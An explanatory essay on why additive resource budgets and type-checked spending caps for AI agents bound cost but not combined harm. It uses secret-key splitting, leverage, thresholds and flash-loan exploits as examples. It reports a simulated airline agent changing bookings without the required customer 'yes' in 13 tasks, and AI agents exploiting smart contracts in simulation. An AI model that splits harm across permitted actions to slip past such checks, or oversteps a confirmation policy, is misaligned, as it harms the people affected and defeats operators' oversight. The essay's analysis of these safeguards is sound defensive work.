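# Why additive resource budgets miss non-additive harms from AI actions

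## Resource budgets, type checking and harms that do not add up

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can send email, edit files, run code or make payments. A common safeguard is a gatekeeper, a trusted program that inspects each action the model proposes and allows or blocks it. A resource budget is a further safeguard, meant to limit the combined effect of many permitted actions. The budget is a fixed total in a unit such as dollars or computing time. Each action deducts a charge, which a ledger records, and the agent has to stop when the remainder cannot cover the next charge. Some recent proposals write the budget into a programming language's types, so that a compiler can check the bookkeeping before anything runs.

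An additive resource budget limits the total resources that an AI's actions use. It may not limit their combined harm, because the harms of separate actions often do not simply add.

### Checking actions one at a time

The basic guarantee of a gatekeeper is easy to prove. In *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026), a trusted verifier must accept every action before the system applies it. When the verifier rejects a proposal, a trusted fallback supplies a repair that must pass the same check. The proof does not depend on where the proposal came from, so the guarantee covers a hostile model as well as a careless one. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a version of this around a compiler. Their agent submits short programs in the language Scala instead of calling tools directly. The programs' types record which files,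 network connections and other resources each piece of code can reach, and code runs only if it passes the compiler's checks.

No gatekeeper of this kind can approve everything that is harmless. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) gives the example of a plan that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe only if it finds one. The plan is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproven, is true. A budget is much easier to check, which is part of its appeal, since the amount left in the ledger only has to be at least as large as the next charge.

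Approving steps separately also leaves a gap. Odersky and colleagues point out that an agent might read a secret in one step and send it out in a later one, even if the rules permitted both steps, though their types track that particular flow. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, describe per-action checks as the dominant safeguard and prove that some violations of an overall policy do not appear in any single run, only in the difference between two runs. This worry predates AI agents. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, trace it to McCullough's result in computer security that two systems can each pass as secure and still form an insecure system when connected.

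### Budgets that a program cannot copy

A type is a label that the compiler uses to check what a program may do with a value. Ordinary types let code read a value any number of times, or not at all. This is a problem for budgets because a program holding 10 units could copy the value, give one copy to each of two helpers, and let them spend 20 units in total.

Linear types rule this out by requiring a program to use each value exactly once. They come from linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard published in 1987. Affine types require a program to use each value at most once, so it may drop a value but not copy it. *Linear Logic for Delegation Risk Budgets* explains that the programming language Rust is affine in this sense.

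Suppose an agent holds a budget of 10 units and wants to delegate work to two helpers. It calls a split operation, which uses up the 10-unit value and returns two new values, worth 6 and 4, one for each helper. If later code tries to spend the original 10, or passes the 6 to another helper as well, the compiler rejects the program before it runs. Suppose the helper with 6 units finishes after spending 5. Under a linear type, its code must still do something with the last unit, such as return it. Under an affine type, the unit can go unused, which is harmless for a spending cap. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, chose affine types for a Rust library for that reason. *Linear Logic & Type Systems* proposes treating risk the same way, as a total that components divide among themselves and cannot duplicate.

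In this example, the type only prevents copying. The split operation uses ordinary arithmetic to divide 10 into 6 and 4, and the compiler doesn't check whether 4 units is the right charge for the action.

Quantitative types use more arithmetic. Conor McBride's *I Got Plenty o’ Nuttin’* labels every variable with an amount: 0, 1, or ω (omega), which stands for any number of uses. These amounts have their own rules for addition and multiplication, so 0 + 1 is 1, but 1 + 1 is ω. When a program applies a function to an argument, the type checker adds what the function needs to what the argument needs. If a function needs π copies of its input for each output, the type checker multiplies to find that ρ outputs need ρ × π copies. *A graded dependent type system with a usage-aware semantics* (2020) describes the general method as a static accounting of resources, done before the program runs, and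 leaves the choice of scale open. If the scale is the whole numbers, a function that reads its input three times needs six uses when it runs twice. This approach also shows how closely linear and affine types are related. According to *Unifying Linearity and Dependency Analyses* (2023), the label 1 can mean "exactly once" (linear) or "at most once" (affine), depending on how the designer orders the amounts.

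The step from counting uses to limiting costs is short. Mannucci and Thuro (2025), in *Resource-Bounded Type Theory*, work with three quantities: the budget r, a bound b that the typing rules compute from the text of the program, and the cost k that the program really incurs when it runs. Their theorem, for programs without recursion, is

k ≤ b ≤ r.

The checker adds up the resources used by steps in sequence. For an if-statement, it adds the resources used by the test to those used by the more demanding branch, since only one branch will run and nobody knows in advance which. Suppose the test uses 1 unit, the long branch 6 and the short branch 3, ignoring small fixed overheads. The bound is 7, which is within a budget of 10. Two such statements in a row have a bound of 14. Because the checker has to decide before the run, it rejects them, even though a run that took the short branch both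 times would use only 8 units.

The rules as printed underestimate resource use in one case. If a program passes a resource-intensive function to another function that calls it twice, the bound counts the resource use of its body once, although the body runs twice. Multiplying by the number of uses, as quantitative types do, would fix this.

### When a limit on charges is a limit on harm

H(S) is the harm that a set S of actions does, and it is zero for the empty set. Two performances of the same action count as two members of the set. A and B are two sets of actions with no member in common.

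- Harm is additive if H(A ∪ B) = H(A) + H(B). Two mistaken refunds to two different customers are roughly like this.
- It is subadditive if H(A ∪ B) ≤ H(A) + H(B). Deleting a file that another action has already deleted costs nothing more.
- It is superadditive if H(A ∪ B) > H(A) + H(B). Blocking one of a building's two fire exits is a nuisance, and blocking both can kill people. (Mathematicians usually let "superadditive" include the case of equality; here it means strictly more.)

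It is tempting to conclude that a budget works for additive harm and fails for the rest. That is too strict. Let c(a) be the charge for action a, and B₀ the budget. The gatekeeper and the types together guarantee that the charges in any permitted set S sum to at most B₀. To get from there to harm, the designer needs one more thing, a constant M such that

H(S) ≤ M × (sum of c(a) over all actions a in S)

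for every set S that the agent could carry out. It follows at once that H(S) ≤ M × B₀. The charges must dominate the harm, and additivity appears nowhere in the argument.

Subadditive harm meets the condition with M = 1 if each action's charge equals the harm it would do alone. Some superadditive harm meets it too. Suppose n misleading messages do n² units of harm, because each one makes the others more believable, and each message has a charge of 1. A budget of 10 then permits ten messages and at most 100 units of harm, which corresponds to M = 10. But a budget of 20 permits 400 units of harm. Doubling the budget quadruples the worst case rather than doubling it, and the ledger would not show this.

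The condition fails when actions with a charge of zero do harm together, because any constant multiplied by zero is still zero. A minimum charge per action fixes this only formally, since the resulting bound can be too high to be useful. If ten actions at the minimum charge are enough to do a billion dollars of damage, a budget that permits ten such actions can bound the harm no lower than a billion dollars.

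The charges deducted from the budget must also not be too low. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, considers the case where nobody can compute an action's true risk charge exactly, so the gatekeeper deducts an estimate. If all the estimates are at or above the true charges with probability 1 − δ, then with at least that probability the true charges for all the agent's actions sum to no more than the budget. This result does not establish that the true charges are at least as large as the harm.

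### Two halves of a key

A ledger can go wrong even when its designer is free to replace addition with any other formula. For example, suppose someone splits a secret key into two pieces, L and R. L is a string of random digits, and R is the key with those digits added to it. Either piece alone reveals nothing about the key, but anyone who holds both can subtract L from R to recover it. Suppose also that publishing the key does 100 units of harm.

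An agent does no harm if it publishes only L, only R, or L twice, but publishing L and then R causes a harm of 100.

| Actions | Separate harm scores | Joint harm |
|---|---|---|
| Publish L, publish R | 0, 0 | 100 |
| Publish L, publish L again | 0, 0 | 0 |

No formula F that computes joint harm from the separate scores can both count the leak as harmful and leave the agent useful, whether F is the sum, the maximum, the sum of squares or anything else. In both rows the input is the same pair of zeros, so the output is the same number, F(0, 0). If that number is 0, the ledger records no harm for the leak. If it is 100, the ledger records as much harm as a stolen key for printing the same noise twice, and for any other pair of harmless actions, including two weather lookups. An agent with a budget below 100 could then hardly do anything.

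This failure is stronger than superadditivity because the harm is not even compositional. A measure is compositional if its value for a combination can be worked out from the values of the parts and how they are combined. The term comes from the study of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the traditional principle that the meaning of a whole is determined by the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. The rule for if-statements takes a maximum, so it is compositional but not additive, and a type checker can handle it. The n² harm of the misleading messages is also compositional for anyone who knows the curve, because the square roots of the separate harms add. In the key example, both rows have the same scores and the same mode of combination, one publication followed by another, but the harm differs.

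Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a formal counterpart using two harmless abilities, one forbidden result, and a rule that both abilities together produce the result. A system with only one of the abilities is safe, but a system with both can reach the forbidden result, so the union of two safe sets need not be safe. Spera grants that the observation is old and that security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine permissions. Spera also finds that tools depend on one another in this "both together" way in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. Those runs were ordinary tasks, so the figure suggests that the structure is common but doesn't measure how often the results are harmful.

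What rescues the situation, where anything does, is a better record. Spera's model can compute whether a combination is safe as long as it keeps the list of abilities on each side and not just the verdict "safe". The same goes for the key. A ledger that notes which pieces are already public can charge nothing for L, nothing for a repeat of L, and 100 for R once L is out. Chen gives this idea a general form. Let E be the exposure so far, which may be a list of several quantities, and let Φ(E) be the price of that exposure. The charge for an action is the increase it causes,

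Φ(E after) − Φ(E before).

Over a whole sequence of actions, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total is Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. An agent therefore gains nothing by splitting one large action into many small ones, and the ledger can still be an ordinary running total.

*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which splitting exposure across separate ledgers avoids a charge. An agent can issue refunds, and a ledger incurs no charge if its refunds total $100 or less. Ten $100 refunds, each in its own ledger, therefore cost nothing, while the same $1,000 in a single ledger costs $500. The paper proposes settling everything under common control together.

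All of this assumes, as Chen states openly, that the loss depends on earlier actions only through the recorded exposure and known outside conditions. A ledger that counts the pieces published, without noting which ones, records "two" in both rows of the table, so it is no better than the harm scores. Someone has to know beforehand which facts matter. That is easy for halves of a key, but very hard for everything an AI agent might publish, build or switch on.

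### Expected loss and the chance of a catastrophe

So far H has been a known quantity of harm. In practice the harm is uncertain, and a designer might budget for the average instead. *Delegation Risk*, an overview of a framework for handing tasks to AI systems, defines risk as the expected loss, which is the probability of each kind of harm multiplied by its damage, summed over all kinds. When the damages add, so do the expected losses, even if the events that cause them are linked.

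Unlike expected loss, the chance of a catastrophe depends on how failures are connected. Imagine 100 agents, each with a 1% chance of a failure that costs $1 million. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is about 63%. If they have a shared trigger, meaning one event that makes every agent take the same risky action together, that chance is only 1%, but all 100 agents fail at once. Suppose the owner can absorb ten failures but not eleven. The chance of ruin is then about six in a billion with independent failures and 1% with a shared trigger, which is more than a million times higher. The expected-loss ledger misses this difference because it shows $1 million in both cases.

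An expected-loss budget still limits the chance of a large loss. By Markov's inequality, the chance of losing at least $11 million is at most the expected loss divided by $11 million, or about 9%, however the failures are linked. But 9% is a loose limit on the chance of ruin, and it would not be reassuring for existential risks.

A designer could budget the probabilities directly. The chance that at least one of several catastrophes happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the sum is a safe upper limit even when the events are linked. But it covers only catastrophes that a single action could cause. In the key example, the leak needs both L and R, so it appears in neither action's probability. Nobody knows how to measure a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the world, either. An objection on the forum LessWrong to *Risk Contracts*, a proposal to budget risk, contrasts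 risk with carbon emissions, which are easy to measure and have roughly linear effects.

### Where additivity breaks

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe one route to disaster as a row of properties joined by plus signs, and warn that the signs mean "a combination of properties, not numerical addition". The non-additive harms that cause trouble for budgets take four main forms. With aggregated information, facts that reveal nothing separately reveal a secret or identify a person when combined. With combined outputs, pieces of text, code or equipment that are harmless on their own become dangerous together. With leverage, a small amount of the budgeted resource has a large effect, as when a command that uses little of the budget moves a large sum of someone else's money. With thresholds, harm stays near zero until some quantity passes a certain level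 and then jumps, so the action that crosses the line may look exactly like the ones before it.

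## Token Budgets: a spending cap for AI agents with type-checked ownership

Financial cost is the simplest harm to cap. AI companies sell access to their models by the token, a chunk of text a few characters long, and an agent stuck in a loop keeps buying tokens until somebody notices. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a team whose two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Khan's library, Token Budgets, is meant to prevent this kind of overspending. It uses affine types, so a program can spend or drop a budget but cannot copy it.

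### The catalogue of overruns

Khan first collected failures from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. He searched the bug reports of 21 projects for words like "runaway" and "infinite loop", found 167 candidates and kept 110. Each project had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and either offered a budget setting or had a bug report about runaway costs. Of the 110 reports, 63 are confirmed overruns that users reported. In most of the other 47, maintainers admit that their software had no working spending limit, or users ask for one.

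Individual losses are mostly small. The largest was about $2,150, and one user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days. The most common cause, in 27 of the 110 entries, is a retry loop, in which an agent repeats a failing step. Another 11 entries involve several sub-agents spending at once. These counts are rough, because a second person who sorted the entries by cause agreed with the first only moderately (0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two people agreed much more closely (0.84) on labels such as "fixed bug" and "feature request", but the figure of 63 comes from a separate grouping, so that agreement doesn't directly support it.

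The catalogue shows that overruns recur across projects with different authors and in every year from 2023 to 2026. As Khan acknowledges, it can't show how common they are, because Khan chose projects partly for their cost complaints and nobody counted the runs without overruns. To check the search terms, Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects without filtering for budget problems and found qualifying reports in 12. That makes recurrence more believable, although only one person judged those reports, and the result still doesn't measure the share of runs that go over budget.

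Khan also observes that the catalogue has no case of anyone preventing an overrun before a user paid. That isn't much evidence about prevention, since people rarely file bug reports about charges they avoided.

### A budget from creation to disposal

The library counts money in units of a thousandth of a cent. Suppose an operator gives an agent 50,000 units, or 50 cents. Only code on a list the operator keeps may create this value.

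1. The agent splits off 10,000 units for a helper and keeps 40,000. The program then moves the 10,000 into the helper's task.
2. The helper wants to summarize a document. The library estimates the most that the call could cost, say 3,000 units, and deducts that before sending anything. The helper now has 7,000 units and a receipt.
3. The provider reports that the call cost 1,200 units. The helper turns in the receipt and gets 1,800 back, which brings it to 8,800. If the call had failed, the helper would have lost the whole 3,000.
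4. The next call has an estimate of 9,000 units. The library refuses it, even if the real cost would have been 3,000.
5. The helper returns its 8,800 units, and the agent merges them with its own 40,000. The total is 48,800, which is the original budget less the 1,200 spent.

If the helper crashes before the last step, its 8,800 units disappear, but the cap holds.

The type does not fix what a unit is worth, so a program compiles whether or not its dollar values are right. Khan's own sample code splits off 10,000 units and labels them $0.01 in a comment, but at the library's stated unit they are worth $0.10.

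### What the compiler proves and what the operator assumes

Khan tested the compiler's checks with nine small programs that each break one rule, for example by copying a budget or spending the original after a split. The compiler rejected all nine. The program enforces the cap itself by ordinary subtraction as it runs, and linking that subtraction to the real bill requires assumptions.

| Property | What it rests on | What could undo it |
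|---|---|---|
| No copying, double spending or use after delegation | Rust's compiler | Code that can create new budgets, or unsafe code in an outside package |
| A call goes ahead only if its estimate fits the remaining budget | A subtraction at run time | Calls that bypass the library |
| The estimate is at least the real cost | Assumption, which Khan tested on samples | Unusual prompts, price rises, hidden reasoning tokens |
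| The reported cost is at least the real cost | Assumption | Missing or wrong reports from the provider |

Together these give the guarantee

sum of real costs ≤ sum of charges ≤ initial budget.

The compiler and the subtraction ensure that the second inequality holds. The first depends on the two assumptions, which no type checker can prove because the provider controls prices and billing. Khan also leaves open whether the compiled program keeps every property of the source code, though no live test showed it failing to do so.

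The estimates matter most in practice. For Anthropic's models, the library doubles its raw estimate. Khan's worst observed undercount was a factor of 1.88, on prompts with nested tool descriptions, so doubling covered it with about 6% to spare.

Khan then compared the library with five existing tools on a task that makes an agent retry, with a cap of 2,000 units (2 cents). All five tools exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, and the library never did. Some of the five check the cost only after each call, so they always let through the call that breaks the cap. Others limit the number of steps, which is a poor proxy for cost. In a second test, with a cap of 540 units, one framework's limit of five iterations let average spending on an Anthropic model reach about 14 times the cap. The library spent nothing in that test because it blocked the first call.

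### Three sub-agents and one balance

The experiment that isolates the effect of the types runs three sub-agents at the same time. Each tries to make one model call, which is estimated at 31 units but actually uses 23.

In the faulty version, written in Python, three sub-agents share one balance of 60 units. Each checks the balance before its call and records the cost afterwards. All three read 60, which is more than the 31 units each checks for, so they all send their requests. Each call costs 23 units, for a total of 69. Programmers call this a race because the result depends on the order in which the sub-agents read and update the balance.

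| Version | Budget | Calls made | Units spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split in three | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split in three | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

A lock lets only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and deduct its estimate. The last version cost 1 unit because it used a much shorter prompt. None of the four disciplined alternatives listed in the detailed results went over budget, though Khan counts three in the summary.

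The 30 out of 30 result is less impressive than it looks because Khan turned off the model's randomness, which made the runs nearly identical. They show how the race happens but don't measure how often it would happen in real use. With a budget of 69 units or more, the faulty version would have stayed within its limit too.

In the third row, splitting 60 units three ways gave each sub-agent 20, which is less than the estimate of 31, so all three calls were refused and no work got done. If the sub-agents had shared the budget and taken turns, two calls would have fitted. The first would have reserved 31 units and got 8 back, leaving 37 for the second.

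A careful Python programmer gets the same protection as a Rust programmer, but Rust catches the mistake at compile time. Khan translated the faulty version into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected each one. With a single agent, no race can occur, and a four-line Python counter using the same estimates matched the library exactly, with no overruns in 30 runs. The types provide useful but narrow protection against a programmer's mistakes in delegation. None of the 21 projects in the catalogue uses Rust, so their developers would have to rewrite their software to get this protection.

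### The price of a safe estimate

The library's estimates must never be too low, so they are usually too high. Over 5,190 calls, its default method reserved 6.2 times the real cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times. An adaptive method lowers the median to 2.1. Counting the tokens with the provider's own tool brings the ratio close to 1 but adds one to two seconds to every call.

The refunds return most of the excess, but the library still stops early. In a live test with a real Rust agent framework, Khan gave an agent 40 tasks and a cap of 5 cents. The agent completed 22 tasks and spent 4.04 cents, and the library refused the other 18. Almost a fifth of the money was left, but that was not enough to cover the next estimate.

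Refunds also weaken the cap, because the library gives back the difference between the estimated cost and the cost the provider reports. If the report is too low, the refund is too large. Khan simulated this with a cap of 2,000 units. When reports showed half the real cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap. When they showed a fifth, every session exceeded it, by 138% on average, and the ledger showed nothing wrong. Checking the real bill every three calls cut the average excess to 23%. An operator who takes no refunds doesn't need to trust the reports, but each overestimate then reduces the work the agent can do. Khan cites four bug reports of missing or wrong usage figures in one popular framework.

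Hidden reasoning is a bigger problem. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers bill for this text even when the customer can't see it. Khan says this text is 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. The library's guarantee assumes that a provider never bills more output tokens than the limit in the request. Khan argues that reasoning models break this assumption, because the limit doesn't cover hidden tokens. The library might then reserve enough for a short answer and approve a call that costs many times more.

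The providers' documentation suggests that the problem is smaller than this. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the output limit covers both reasoning and visible text, and Anthropic's *Thinking* calls its own version "a strict limit". A reservation can therefore be sound if it covers the whole limit, not just the expected answer. It has to be large, though, since OpenAI advises new users to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens. At $5 per million output tokens, a visible answer of 300 tokens costs 0.15 cents, but the reservation would be 12.5 cents, so the helper with 10 cents could not make a single call.

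Khan recommends setting the provider's separate budget for thinking tokens as the main control. Anthropic's newer models reject this setting. On the older models that accept it, the budget is "a target rather than a strict cap", according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*.

### Keeping delegated budgets within the parent's

Ye and Tan's system applies a similar idea without special types. An Agent Contract specifies an agent's task, its deadline, what counts as success, and how much of each resource it may use. The rule for delegation is

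R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ ≤ R_parent,

where R₁ to Rₙ are the budgets that an agent gives to its sub-agents. The rule applies separately to tokens, dollars, web searches and so on. Because each sub-agent must follow it too, the total can't grow however many levels of delegation there are. If an agent with 100 units gives out 60 and 40, and the first sub-agent passes on 35 and 25, the two at the bottom together still have only 60. An agent that spends money itself has to count that as well. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) adds the parent's own costs to the left-hand side and checks the whole plan before the first model call.

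Agents can use more tokens than they are allocated. Ye and Tan point out that token use is known only after a call returns, so their monitor can stop the next call but not the one in progress. They tested their allocation rule on 50 research topics with a team of three agents and report no violations. Yet in one trial, an agent allocated 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. Khan's method prevents such overspending by reserving tokens in advance, as long as the estimates are high enough.

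The rule also works only if amounts cannot be negative. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that splits an agent's budget when it hands off work, and reports that an early version accepted negative numbers. An agent with 10 units could give a sub-agent −5 and keep 15 to spend, because the two amounts still add up to 10. Khan's library prevents this by storing budgets as whole numbers that cannot go below zero.

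Khan's types protect a budget inside one running program, but agents often run on several machines and lose contact, which causes a less obvious failure. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) give an example in which workers A and B may each make one payment. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. The controller assumes that A has stopped running and refunds its share, which B then spends. A's original payment then goes through as well, making three payments on a budget for two, even though each step looked reasonable in the ledger. Zhu and Wang propose keeping the charge in place until there is proof that the payment did not happen, and writing it off permanently if no proof arrives.

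### Equal bills, unequal harm

Changes to the accounting can fix all these failures, because the harm here is the money the operator spends, which is also the resource being budgeted. Each charge is at least what its call costs, so the constant M that links harm to charges is 1. The purpose and order of the calls make no difference. If the two agents in Ye and Tan's story had shared a cap of $500, the loss would have been $500 instead of $47,000.

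The same reasoning does not protect anyone else. Sikaroudi's experiment compared two customer service agents for a simulated airline whose policy required an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. The simulated customers pushed back when asked to confirm, with lines like "just do it and stop asking". In the first run, on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, an ordinary agent changed bookings without a "yes" in 13 tasks and cost $1.76. A second agent, which could not see the booking tools until the customer agreed, made no such changes and cost $1.64, so a $2 cap would have let both finish.

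The zero is partly a result of the test design, since Sikaroudi used the same test for "yes" to control the second agent and to score it. But the 13 tasks still show what can happen in a run that costs $1.76. An operator also can't assume that the cheaper run is the safer one. On OpenAI's older model gpt-4.1, the agent that waited for a "yes" cost $3.47, while the ordinary one cost $3.13.

Two runs that cost the same can differ in harm by any amount. Suppose an agent with a budget of 10 cents is deleting old files for a hospital. In one run, it reads some directory listings and then deletes archive_a, a folder of old test output. In the other, it reads the same listings but deletes archive_b, which holds the only copy of the patient records. The two delete commands differ by one letter. The provider bills 5 cents for each run, and the deletion itself costs nothing.

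No value of M makes the bound hold for every folder. If M were $1 million of harm per dollar charged, a run costing 5 cents could do at most $50,000 of harm, and the claim would fail for any folder worth more than that. A larger M only raises the folder value needed to break the bound. One command does all the harm, so the problem is leverage rather than a combination of actions, and adding up the charges more carefully would not help.

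The agent's permissions limit the damage to the value of everything it can delete. Halving the budget to 5 cents would not change the worst case, while removing access to archive_b would prevent this loss at any budget. For this reason, *Agent libOS* (2026) separates permissions from budgets. Its budget limits how much permitted work may run, but "does not authorize that work".

Some designers add budgets in other units. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes six ceilings for a chain of agents, including one on compute cost, one on irreversible effects, and one on cumulative "blast radius", meaning how much an agent's actions could damage. Either of the last two could in principle count deleting one folder more heavily than deleting the other. But somebody first has to decide how much deleting archive_b should count, and the provider's price list gives no basis for that decision.

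## Flash loans: large losses with every token accounted for

A dollar budget can't measure the harm from lost patient records. It can also miss financial losses, and flash loans provide the clearest examples. A flash loan is a loan without collateral that the borrower takes out and repays within one transaction on a blockchain, a database that many computers share. The lenders are smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically.

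A transaction can contain many steps, and either all of them take effect or none do. A flash loan puts borrowing and repayment in the same transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the network cancels every step, including the loan, and the borrower loses only a processing fee. The lender runs no risk of default, so there is no need to check the borrower's identity or assets.

Suppose a coin sells for $1.00 on one exchange and $1.01 on another. A trader with no savings can borrow $1 million, buy the coins, sell them, repay the loan and keep $10,000, ignoring fees and the effect of the trades on prices. Mandin (2025), in *Risk-Free Uncollateralized Lending in Decentralized Markets*, classified over three-quarters of flash loans as trades of this kind. The first flash loan, in January 2020, was for $33.10. In 2024, 10 million flash loans totaled more than $2 trillion.

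### A receipt that the borrower cannot discard

On Ethereum, the blockchain where flash loans began, the lender's program typically compares its balance before and after the loan and cancels the transaction if money is missing. Each lender's programmers have to write this check correctly. Trail of Bits' *How Sui Move rethinks flash loan security* (2025) gives the example of Fei Protocol, which lost $80 million because its program let an attacker withdraw the collateral for a loan before it had recorded the loan.

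The programming language Move, which the blockchain Sui uses, can build the duty to repay into a type. Programmers add markers called "abilities" to a type to let code copy, discard or store its values. The Move Book's *Pattern* calls a value whose type has no markers a "hot potato", and code can't copy, discard or store it. Sui's *Flash Loans* describes how an exchange called DeepBook uses a hot potato as a loan receipt.

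1. The borrower calls the lending function, which returns the coins and a receipt. The receipt records the amount, the currency and the pool that the coins came from.
2. The borrower uses the coins.
3. The borrower passes the repayment and the receipt to the repayment function. It checks all three details against the receipt, puts the coins back in the pool and destroys the receipt.

Only the lender's code can destroy the receipt, and it does so only in the repayment function. A borrower who does not repay still holds the receipt, which nobody can keep or discard under Move's rules, so the whole transaction fails.

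The receipt needs a linear type, because under Khan's affine types a borrower could drop the receipt and keep the money. As with Khan's split operation, the type provides only part of the guarantee. It forces the borrower to call the repayment function, and ordinary arithmetic inside that function checks the amount.

### Beanstalk: a two-thirds majority for one transaction

Beanstalk was a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that issued Bean, a coin meant to be worth one dollar. Users who deposited coins received votes, which controlled the contracts and everyone's deposits. Under an emergency rule, a proposal could take effect as soon as it was 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the votes.

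In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal that would hand over the deposits in Beanstalk Farms, waited a day, and borrowed enough money to pass it. PostQuantum's *How a $1B Flash Loan Led to the $182M Beanstalk Farms Exploit* reports that the attacker had used their own money to buy 212,858 Bean the day before, which gave them enough votes to submit a proposal. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* lists the sums moved during the attack.

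| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Attacker's own outlay | about $213,000 |
| Main loan, in three dollar-based coins | $1,000,000,000 |
| Repayment of that loan | $1,000,900,000 |
| Share of the vote during the transaction | over 78% |
| Amount the attacker kept | about $76 million |
| Beanstalk's loss | about $182 million |

The attacker also borrowed smaller amounts of two other coins and repaid those.

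Estimates of the loss depend on how Bean is valued. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the account by the development team, Beanstalk Farms, reports a theft of about $77 million in assets other than Beanstalk's own. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, put the damage at $182 million. The larger figure seems to count Bean at its intended price of a dollar, although it traded at 22 cents after the attack. If each Bean and each pool share is worth a dollar, the tokens on CertiK's list, minus those the attacker had just deposited, total about $183 million.

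The attacker repaid every lender and paid $900,000 in fees on the main loan. A hot-potato receipt would have changed nothing, because it enforces repayment and the attacker repaid. A ledger that charged the attacker only for personal funds would have recorded $213,000, or about $1.1 million if it also counted the loan fees, which came out of the proceeds. Each dollar of the attacker's own money led to roughly $850 of loss. The outlay did not determine that ratio, which depended on how much lenders had available and how much other people had deposited in Beanstalk.

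The vote added a threshold effect. Assume that votes rise in proportion to the money borrowed, and that a $1 billion loan gives 78% of them. The other depositors' votes are then equivalent to a loan of about $282 million, so a loan of L million dollars gives a share of

L / (L + 282).

An attacker who borrows $500 million gets 64% of the vote, which is too little to pass the proposal, and takes nothing. Borrowing $600 million gives 68%, which is enough to take everything. Two $300 million loans would each give about 52% and do no harm if used separately, but used in the same transaction they would pass the proposal. The harm is superadditive even though the loan amounts are additive.

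Stephens argues in *Flash loan governance vulnerability* that the loan made the attack "cheap, not possible", since anyone rich enough could have bought the votes. Beanstalk's mistake was to count votes from the deposits it held at that moment. If it had used the deposits held before voting opened, money borrowed for one transaction would have carried no votes. The project's leaders conceded this, writing that Beanstalk lacked a "flash loan resistant measure" of the vote, according to The Paypers.

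Stephens also says that attacks of this type were still largely undocumented when Beanstalk launched. But two years before the attack, *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) had described how an attacker could use a flash loan to take over the voting system of Maker, another issuer of a dollar-based coin.

### Cetus: conserved coins and a wrong calculation

Move's type system covers every coin, not just the loan receipt, so it might seem to offer more protection. In *Resources*, Blackshear, Dill and colleagues (2020) proved for a simplified version of the language that a transaction can create or destroy a coin only through the code that defines that coin. They compare this to the conservation of mass.

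The paper also acknowledges the limits of its proof, using the example of a savings bank that takes a customer's coin and returns a credit, which the customer can later exchange for money. The types ensure that the coin goes into the bank and the credit comes out, but they would not stop a programmer from starting the deposit function with "let amt = 7", which would give every customer a credit of 7 regardless of what they paid in.

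Cetus, the largest exchange on Sui, had a mistake of this kind. Customers deposited coins in its pools and received shares they could later redeem. The code that calculated the required deposit worked with very large numbers. A library function was supposed to reject any number that would overflow, or lose its leading digits because it was too long to store, but the function used the wrong limit, so the required deposit sometimes came out far too small. On May 22, 2025, an attacker acquired huge shares for almost nothing and redeemed them at full value. *Inside The $223M Cetus Exploit* (MoveJay, 2025) puts the loss at about $223 million across several pools. The attacker also used flash borrowing and repaid it.

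A small example shows why conservation didn't help. A pool holds 1,000 coins that belong to other people. A newcomer deposits 1 coin, and the code wrongly records a claim to 900. The newcomer redeems the claim for 900 coins, leaving 101 in the pool. The total is 1,001 before and after. The program never copied or lost a coin, so it satisfies the type rules, which don't determine how many coins a claim should be worth.

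Move stops a program when ordinary addition or multiplication overflows. MoveJay explains that this protection does not cover the operation Cetus used, which shifts a number's binary digits to the left, so developers write their own checks for it. MoveJay concludes that security "is not a property of a language". That is a fair warning about Move's reputation, but the guarantee Trail of Bits described, that borrowers repay flash loans, held throughout.

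Most of the money came back because people intervened. The operators of the computers that run Sui blocked the attacker's accounts and froze about $162 million, and operators representing 90.9% of the stake later voted to recover it. The attacker had already moved about $60 million to Ethereum.

### AI agents and the price of finding a flaw

Finding flaws like these used to require a skilled person. In December 2025 Anthropic published a study in which Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AI agents on simulated copies of blockchains, using 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts, for $550.1 million in simulated theft. Some of those flaws might have been in the models' training data, but on flaws that attackers first used after the training data ended, three models together still took up to $4.6 million in simulation.

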